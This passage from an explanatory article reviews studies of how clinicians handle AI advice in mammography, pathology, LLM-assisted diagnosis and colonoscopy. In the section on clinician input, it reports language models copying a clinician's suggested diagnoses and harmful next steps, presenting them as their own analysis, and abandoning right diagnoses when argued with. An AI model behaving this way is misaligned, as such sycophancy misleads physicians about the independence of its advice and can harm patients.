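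The trial's published results can't answer this question, because the AI did not score the control group's mammograms. Researchers could run it on those images now and compare how many low-scoring cancers radiologists found in each group. They could also check whether that comparison changed during the trial. The increase in cancer detection was 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the AI and trusted it more. Greater trust would help radiologists find the cancers that the AI flags, but it could also make them more likely to overlook the ones it misses.

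## Pathology slides: correct estimates given up for wrong ones

In two experiments in pathology, where specialists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, participants read the same slides with and without AI advice. The Swedish trial had no such comparison for mammograms, so it could not show whether radiologists missed cancers they would have found alone. In both pathology experiments, participants were more accurate on average with AI, but they also gave up some correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Neither experiment was designed to test whether overrides were better than chance, although the figures from one imply that pathologists did better than chance at detecting cancer.

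### Estimating the share of tumour cells

The first experiment has produced three papers, beginning with *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight pathology experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure for genetic tests on tumours, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Counting every cell takes too long, so pathologists usually estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

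Each participant judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI, a real program that detects individual cells, was very accurate on about half of the images and made errors of various sizes on the rest. For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second timer and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but they could still answer after time ran out.

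The average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points without the AI to 12.0 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But everyone worked without the AI first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The papers also don't compare the aided estimates with the AI's own, so they don't show whether the experts did better than the AI alone.

### From a percentage to a right or wrong answer

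To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues had to sort percentage estimates into right and wrong. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. One common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

The cutoff has a practical purpose, but it treats some small changes as errors and ignores some large ones. If the true share is 30%, a pathologist who changes an estimate from 28% to 22% counts as having gone from right to wrong, while one who changes it from 30% to 80% counts as right both times.

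Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations. In another 29, a participant moved from the wrong side of the cutoff to the correct side after correct advice. Participants who crossed the cutoff to agree with the AI therefore ended up wrong slightly more often than right. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the counts leave out anyone who crossed the cutoff against the AI's advice, so the total number of correct answers may have risen or fallen. Average error improved, but it could have done so in either case, because moving from 80% to 60% when the true share is 60% removes 20 points of error without crossing the cutoff.

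The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where a negative consultation was impossible because the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. If, for example, the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong in 100 of the 560 estimates, the 38 negative consultations would mean that people gave up their right answer in 38% of those cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% found in other medical fields. This similarity is weak support because the rates depend on how often each AI was wrong.

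Also, nobody judged the images twice without the AI. Estimates were off by 14 points on average, so some people would have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway. The AI therefore probably did not cause all 38 negative consultations or all 29 corrections.

### What the timer changed

The table combines results from the 2024 and 2026 papers. The weights in the last two rows come from a statistical model of how participants reached their final estimates.

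| Result | No timer | Ten-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the AI (points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI (points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in negative consultations (points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the participant's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, but the errors in them were about 8 points larger. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people under pressure relied more on the AI and so followed it further when it was wrong. This may be true, but each group had only 19 cases, so the 8-point difference has a rough margin of error of 12 points either way.

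The evidence that people relied more on the AI when hurried is somewhat better. Average reliance, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which chance would not easily explain. However, the score counts any change between a person's first and second estimates, even one away from the advice. Someone who first says 40%, sees the AI say 60% and then says 20% gets a score of 0.33. A hurried person's estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which would raise the score even if nobody paid more attention to the AI.

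A countdown on each image also differs from the pressure in a hospital laboratory, where pathologists have a pile of cases to finish by the end of the day.

### Influence is not the same as bias

The 2026 paper also looks for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. Across all 560 estimates, the model was roughly

final estimate = 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

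Rosbach and colleagues take the 0.44 as evidence of anchoring on the AI. Part of it could arise without any influence from the AI, because the AI's and the participant's estimates were based on the same cells. If the AI's 60% is correct and the participant's earlier 40% was a slip, the participant's second estimate will tend to be closer to 60% whether or not they see the AI's.

Even if the whole 0.44 reflects influence, that much influence isn't clearly excessive. The paper cites research suggesting that people should normally move about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice. The AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so giving the two similar weight seems sensible. The model therefore does not show automation bias on average.

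When the AI was closer to the truth, participants gave its estimate a weight of 0.74 and their own 0.26. When it was further away, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64. This is the experiment's closest measure of whether participants could tell good advice from bad, and it suggests that they partly could. It probably overstates their ability because of reversion to the mean, since the AI was often closer when the participant's first estimate was unusually poor.

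More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Those with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower on reliance than those with under 5, although only two people were in the less experienced group. Participants who had been more confident when working alone also relied slightly less on the AI. Neither result shows that these people were better at rejecting wrong advice, since they may have discounted good advice as well. Experienced pathologists may also give more consistent estimates, which would lower their reliance scores. People who felt more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, but they may have felt confident because the AI agreed with them.

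The papers don't report how often participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Without those rates, we can't tell from the experiment whether decisions to reject the advice were better than chance. Rosbach and colleagues have published the participants' answers, so the rates could be calculated.

### When the AI makes the same mistake as the reader

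An AI can also do harm by agreeing with someone who is already wrong. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, call this false confirmation and treat it as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. It differs from a negative consultation, in which the person gives up a right answer, but it still matters for review because a reviewer is unlikely to catch an error they share with the AI.

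For this analysis, the researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than 5 points from the truth. They compared two sets of cases in which the participant's first answer was wrong. In the first set, of 78 cases, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of that answer and wrong in the same direction, while in the second, of 139 cases, it was further away. Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 in the first set and 0.43 in the second. They were also more confident in the first set, averaging 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

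The difference in weights is weak evidence of bias. It is about as large as its standard error, partly because the influences of two numbers that are close together are hard to separate. The researchers also kept cases in the first set only if the final answer was wrong in the same direction as the AI, but did not apply this condition to the second set. The link between agreement and acceptance was weaker under time pressure, but that difference could also be due to chance.

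The higher confidence would be reasonable if the AI and the pathologist made their mistakes independently, but it is misplaced when the same confusing feature of the slide caused both errors. Radiologists made a similar mistake with chest X-rays when they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study of physicians assessing the risk of repeated ear infections, in which false confirmation accounted for two-thirds of all errors. Almost none of those physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it.

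### Missed cancers in a French experiment

The second experiment involved a diagnosis with more direct consequences. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight French pathologists to examine 115 biopsy slides, mostly from the larynx. Most of the panel were already qualified, and three specialised in head and neck disease, although the paper draws lessons for training. The pathologists classified each slide as showing no precancerous change, low-grade change, high-grade change or invasive carcinoma. Two other experts had set the correct answers.

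Every pathologist examined the slides with and without an AI, at least two weeks apart. The order was random, so practice is less likely to have skewed the results than in the German-led experiment. The AI gave a diagnosis, a confidence score and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis.

Pathologists found 88.8% of carcinomas with the AI and 82.7% without it, while the AI alone found 84.6%. They did not mislabel more healthy or precancerous tissue as cancer when using the AI. The eight pathologists each read 39 carcinoma slides per round, for a total of 312 readings. The percentages imply that they missed the carcinoma in about 54 readings without the AI and 35 with it.

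In 19 of those 35 misses, the AI had missed the carcinoma too. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe these as errors induced by the AI, but the same pathologist had apparently found the cancer without the AI in only five of them. The pathologist would probably have missed the other 14 anyway. Five negative consultations are a loss, though a small one beside a net gain of 19 correct readings. Some of the five may reflect ordinary variation, because the slides were hard to read, with crushed tissue or cuts at awkward angles.

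The figures also allow a rough test against chance. The AI missed six of the 39 carcinomas, so pathologists received wrong advice in 48 readings, and they found the cancer in 29 of these (60%). When the AI correctly diagnosed carcinoma, they rejected its diagnosis about 6% of the time. Their discrimination on these slides was therefore at least 54 percentage points. If they had overridden the AI equally often but at random, they would have rejected its advice in about seven of the 48 readings with wrong advice.

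Unlike most of the bail judges, these pathologists also did better than the AI alone, because they corrected 29 of its wrong readings and replaced only about 16 of its correct ones with wrong ones. But the result depends on only six slides that the AI got wrong, and the pathologists' success on those may owe more to what they could see for themselves than to skill in judging the AI.

Other experiments have also found gains. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI, and their accuracy rose from 83.2% without it to 91.7% with it. Agreement between pathologists also rose, as it did in the French experiment and in *iSight* (Leiby, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of stained tissue in which the AI was more accurate than pathologists' first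 readings. But greater agreement is a poor measure of review, because pathologists who all copy the same mistake also agree.

### Experience and confidence scores

Some pathologists identified carcinomas alone but missed them with the AI. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that specialists made less serious mistakes in these cases than the other pathologists did. One specialist accepted the AI's diagnosis of high-grade change, which is still serious enough to prompt treatment. Another rejected the AI's diagnosis of low-grade change and chose high-grade change, which was closer to the correct diagnosis. A newly qualified pathologist and a non-specialist followed the AI to much milder diagnoses. This fits the mammography results, where inexperienced radiologists deferred most, but the evidence comes from four people and a handful of slides.

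All six carcinomas the AI missed had low confidence scores. The score measures the gap between the AI's two most likely diagnoses, so a low score means the AI barely favoured one over the other. The less experienced pathologists saw these scores but still followed the AI, despite a written guide and a tutorial. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose making the warning harder to overlook, for example with a pop-up alert, but they did not test one.

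The results suggest that low-confidence advice helped little. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, pathologists scored 0.52 without such advice and 0.53 with it. When the AI was confident, its advice raised the score from 0.73 to 0.81. Hiding the low-confidence predictions might therefore have lowered pathologists' scores very little.

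An alert would not help prevent the opposite mistake, though. In 15 readings, pathologists downgraded a carcinoma that the AI had identified correctly, and the AI's confidence was high in 12 of those readings.

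## Physicians advised by language models

A language model can advise a physician on a whole case and give reasons and sources for its advice. Physicians seem to judge this advice much better than chance. But the sources a model cites are a poor guide to when it is wrong, and if a physician tells the model what they suspect, it may simply repeat their opinion.

### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The other half received recommendations without planted errors.

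All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. According to the trial's public record, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score gives points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the choice of a top diagnosis and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). Physicians chose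 the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the errors made no difference to the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was twice the average, or about 28 points on the main score and 37 on the top diagnosis. Even then, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians named the right diagnosis in roughly 60% of the flawed cases, so they did not copy everything they were offered. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the flawed advice.

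### The missing group without advice

Both groups had access to AI advice, so the 14-point drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice, as in the mammography experiment with a supposed AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a talk at a Saudi university, mistakenly describes the drop as relative to unassisted physicians.

Earlier research by the same group suggests that the 14 points don't measure the harm done by using a chatbot. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians, and KAUST gives the gain in accuracy as 27.5 points. KAUST's notice credits the training, but all 60 physicians had taken it before the researchers divided them into groups, so access to the model is the likelier cause. The 27.5-point gain from good advice is almost the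 same size as the estimated 28-point loss on the flawed cases, so wrong advice may have left physicians about where they would have been with no advice. The comparison is loose, because it involves different physicians and perhaps different cases.

The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made them any harder to mislead, though people often take it as evidence that training doesn't protect physicians. The published results also leave out physicians' answers before they saw the advice, so readers can't tell how many changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

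### CORA and the physicians' first answers

A later experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), did record first answers. It tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries with a system called CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages and gives them to a language model (Llama 4 Scout in this experiment). CORA then displays the model's answer with the passages it cites.

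Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each cited passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

No physicians reconsidered their answers without CORA, so second thoughts alone could explain part of the gain. They probably explain little of it, because no physician ended up with the right answer in the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first.

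The informative cases are the 219 in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them, and physicians switched to its answer in 110 (64.3%). The physician was right in the other 48, and gave up the right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 (35.4%). Physicians who could not tell good advice from bad would have switched at similar rates in both groups, as most people in the hotel-review experiment did. The second rate is uncertain because it is based on only 48 cases, but its plausible range, roughly 22% to 49%, is still below the range for the first.

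As with the French pathologists, part of this 29-point difference may come from what the physicians already knew rather than from skill in judging the advice. Patients still benefit, because the physicians defer to the advice mostly when they should.

### Better than chance and worse than the software

The table compares what the physicians did in the 219 cases with two alternatives. The second row assumes they switched just as often but picked the cases at random.

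| Handling of the 219 cases | Wrong answers corrected (of 171) | Right answers given up (of 48) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the physicians did | 110 | 17 | 93 |
| Same number of switches, at random | 99 | 28 | 71 |
| Always switching to CORA's answer | 171 | 48 | 123 |

About three-quarters of the gain would have come from switching blindly, because CORA was right in most of the disagreements. The physicians' judgment added the rest, but they would have gained more by deferring to CORA every time.

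The counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, about five percentage points better than the physicians who used it. Physicians overrode its right advice 67 times (10%) and its wrong advice at least 31 times (34%). If they had overridden the same number of decisions at random, only about 12 of those overrides would have been of wrong advice. These physicians closely resemble the reviewer with 840 right decisions in the earlier worked example.

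A 2024 trial with general physicians had a similar outcome. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises it, 50 physicians had median diagnostic scores of 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, but the physicians who had access to it mostly did not use its better answers.

Neither result means that a clinic should leave diagnosis to the software. Exam questions give the physician and the model the same text, but in a clinic the physician would also have information that the model lacks. Exam questions also overstate the model's accuracy. The questions in the CORA experiment came from public collections that the model may have been trained on, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. When they tested the same model on open-ended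 questions from newly published case reports, it answered 62% correctly with CORA's search. Open-ended questions are harder than multiple choice, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the exam result, but physicians with unusual cases would probably receive wrong advice more often than the physicians in the experiment did.

### Citations as a false signal of correctness

Developers add citations so physicians can check an answer against its source. In the CORA experiment, physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one cited passage supported the answer.

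| Physician's response | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Took right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 26.0 points |

Physicians' acceptance of right advice was 43 points higher when a citation appeared to support it, and their acceptance of wrong advice was 57 points higher. With such a citation, they accepted wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. In signal detection terms, the apparent support mainly lowered the amount of evidence physicians wanted before they changed their minds.

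A citation can mislead in this way because a passage may be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. CORA first searches for passages on the topic. The model then picks an answer and lists the passages it used, so a wrong answer can easily appear beside text that looks relevant. Among the 219 cases, physicians saw a supportive citation for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

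So the citations gave some indication of whether CORA was right, but physicians relied on them far too much. When a citation seemed to support CORA's advice, the advice was right in 84% of these cases and physicians followed it in 75%. When no citation seemed to support it, the advice was right in 67% and physicians followed it in 25%.

When physicians found that the evidence did not support CORA's advice, they resisted 92% of the wrong advice but also refused two-thirds of the right advice. CORA was right in 50 of these 75 cases, so accepting its answer every time would have produced more right answers than the physicians gave. Chanda and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians' judgment of the evidence served them well in these cases therefore seems too generous.

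The experiment can't establish that the citations caused the deference. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources more favorably, even though the researchers told them to rate support separately from correctness. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the most worrying figure is based on 23 decisions. Other research makes a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random, and a study in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

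The effect could be stronger in a clinic, where a busy physician may see a respected title under an answer without ever opening the source. The physicians in this study had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the researchers had hidden the names of the guidelines and the textbook.

### When the physician's opinion shapes the advice

CORA gave the same answer whatever the physician thought, but in everyday use a physician may include a suspected diagnosis when asking a model about a case. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined how the physician's opinion changes the model's reply.

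The researchers tested eight language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models ran in 21 configurations, which differed partly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. The researchers then ran the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps attached. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

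The models' answers moved towards the clinician's anyway. The share of runs in which a model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. In a smaller test using lists written by practising clinicians, GPT-4o's share for diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone. Much of that gain may have come from copying the list. When the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with poor ones, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o, the model behind the advice in the Pakistani trial, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro had no measurable loss.

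The models also picked up dangerous suggestions. Physicians had rated how much harm each poor next step could do. Over 20 runs of each case, the average model repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, but only 5% of them in more than half of the runs. The models might have suggested some of these steps without seeing the clinician's list, but GPT-4o's overlap with harmful steps was 34 points higher with the list than without it.

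### Why a steered answer is not a second opinion

A second opinion is useful because the person giving it would probably have said something else if the first opinion were wrong. Suppose a physician's diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. A model that hasn't seen this diagnosis gives the same one in 80% of the cases where the physician is right and in 10% of those where the physician is wrong. Agreement is eight times as likely if the physician is right, so it raises the odds to 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

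Now suppose the physician enters the diagnosis first, and the model agrees with 95% of correct diagnoses and 90% of incorrect ones. Its agreement barely changes the odds, and the chance that the diagnosis is right is still only about 81%. The physician sees the same answer on the screen as when the model answers independently. Someone who mistakes the steered answer for an independent one will be 97% confident when 81% is justified.

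These numbers are invented, but some of the models came close to the second situation. In another part of the study, the researchers let a model choose its diagnosis and then argued against it. GPT-4o changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 100% of runs, and a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one in 97%, so its agreement was almost no evidence of who was right. GPT-5 without extended reasoning made these changes in 86% and 46% of runs, respectively, which makes its agreement more informative. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 made them in only about 27% and 6% of runs, so it was much harder to mislead but also usually kept its wrong diagnoses.

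In the pathology experiments, a confusing slide could mislead both the person and the AI. With a steered language model, the physician's own mistake can cause the AI's, so the physician ends up reviewing a version of their own opinion. An audit that counts overrides would record this as agreement between the physician and the AI. Lopez and colleagues point out that this copying is harder to notice than open flattery, because the model presents the borrowed diagnoses as its own analysis.

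These experiments didn't test how physicians respond to the models' answers, so they don't show how often steered advice leads to a wrong decision. The clinicians' arguments were also shorter and tidier than real ones, and developers have since released newer models. As a simple precaution, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting an easily swayed model's answer before giving it the clinician's view. A physician can still write down a diagnosis beforehand, as in the CORA experiment, as long as it isn't shown to the model.

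Telling the model that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning also helped. With GPT-5 in its non-reasoning mode, the clinician's flawed list had cut the share of runs that included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the statement eliminated this drop and preserved the benefit when the clinician's list was right.

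## Judgment over time: colonoscopy without the AI, and doctors shown contrary results

Most of the medical experiments described so far lasted hours or weeks, too short to reveal much erosion of reviewers' skill or scrutiny. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for it over several months. They found that experienced Polish doctors working without AI detected fewer precancerous growths after their clinics introduced it than before, though the AI may not have been the cause. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians mostly went on believing an AI after seeing results that contradicted it.

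The two studies concern the reviewer's own skill and the ability to learn from outcomes, both of which review depends on over the years. Neither study counted how often reviewers overrode right and wrong advice, so neither tested whether review was better than chance. Reliance on advice can also weaken with time, as it did when Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old bail practice.

### A fall in detection after the AI arrived

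In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths on its lining. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 with the AI in place. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

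The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's marks and concentrated less without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when the AI was on. The experiment supports the idea that AI changes how doctors search, but it doesn't show that the change persists once the AI is off.

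### Busier clinics and different patients

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the data rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those with AI). Harvey (2025), in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, reports that some experts therefore suspect fatigue. But the count excludes screening examinations, which the doctors were no longer doing, so their total workload probably rose by less than the count did.

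The change in patients is harder to dismiss. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas on average, but was also slightly younger, which would lower the number found. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of these differences probably remain. She also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which measure how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Doctors who rush this inspection to get through a waiting list will find fewer adenomas even if their skill has not declined.

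The results on days with the AI also fit poorly with the idea that doctors did worse only because they missed its help. On those days, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. In a trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain here would have raised the rate to about 34%. Something may therefore have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off, such as a change in patients, less time for each examination, or erosion, if doctors had begun to search less carefully on all days. The AI may also have helped these doctors less than it helped those in the trial.

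The fall varied widely between centres. Detection dropped by 12.1 points at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, and by 8.4 points at another. Subtraction from the published counts gives drops of about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high starting rate tends to fall on its own. Without the centre that had the largest drop, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points, which chance alone could explain. Excluding that centre is a harsh test because it removes the data most favourable to the finding, but it shows how much the result depends on one clinic.

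There is also no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight in a smaller number of examinations afterwards, and the average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection.

### The researchers' reply

Budzyń and colleagues argue in the original paper that doctors with this much experience would be unlikely to change over a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI. But it would also be surprising if using AI on some days for three months had destroyed skills built over 28 years. If the AI did cause the fall, a lapse of attention seems more likely than a loss of ability, and such a lapse would probably be easier to reverse.

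In a critical letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that doctors may leave some of the spotting to the AI and put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They call this skill reallocation and say it need not be harmful. The change might be harmless, but the Polish study did not measure those other tasks, and detection with the AI on was no better than it had been before.

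In a reply published alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and say further studies must determine whether the effect is real. This is more cautious than the paper's statement that exposure to AI "reduced" detection, and it fits the evidence better.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. The table compares their results with the Polish ones.

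| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have improved, but after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual doctors, detection without the AI was about the same in the last phase as in the first. This comparison does not adjust for differences between patients, and patients in the last phase were older, which tends to raise detection. The first and last phases were also about 17 months apart on average, so the doctors' own learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

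The experienced doctors offer a closer comparison with Poland. Their odds of finding a growth were 7% lower in the last phase than in the first, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The lower end converts to a fall of roughly five percentage points, so the result doesn't rule out a drop close to the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which doctors might miss first if they searched less carefully. The AI did not measurably help these doctors while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much.

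Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the effect might disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors, like those in Poland, worked both with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline over three years, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included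 developers of the AI.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a more worrying pattern in the same data. Doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team responds in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that doctors hardly need AI to find such large cancers, so the two patient groups probably differed in ways nobody had measured. This is plausible, but unmeasured differences between patients could also have affected the trend the team presents as evidence against erosion.

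Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that skill erosion has made AI look better than it is. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and do worse than usual with the rest, the comparison will exaggerate AI's benefit. A large American study largely avoids this problem by comparing 42 veterans' medical facilities that received AI with 97 control facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI still increased detection significantly. Skill erosion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit, even if it inflates the results of some trials.

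### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

Vinas and colleagues recruited physicians online and asked them to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug of unproven effectiveness. They analysed the answers of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time and knew only how an AI had labelled each patient, with 30 labelled as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat the patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

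The labels had no bearing on recovery. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the other, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without treatment, so the drug was useless. At the end, physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which is 50 for the working drug and 0 for the useless one.

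The numbers of recoveries in the table are rough arithmetic from the average treatment rates.

| Drug and AI's label | Patients treated | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, high sensitivity | 89% | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, low sensitivity | 56% | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 51.0 | 50 |
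| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78% | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 37% | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 | 47.2 | 0 |

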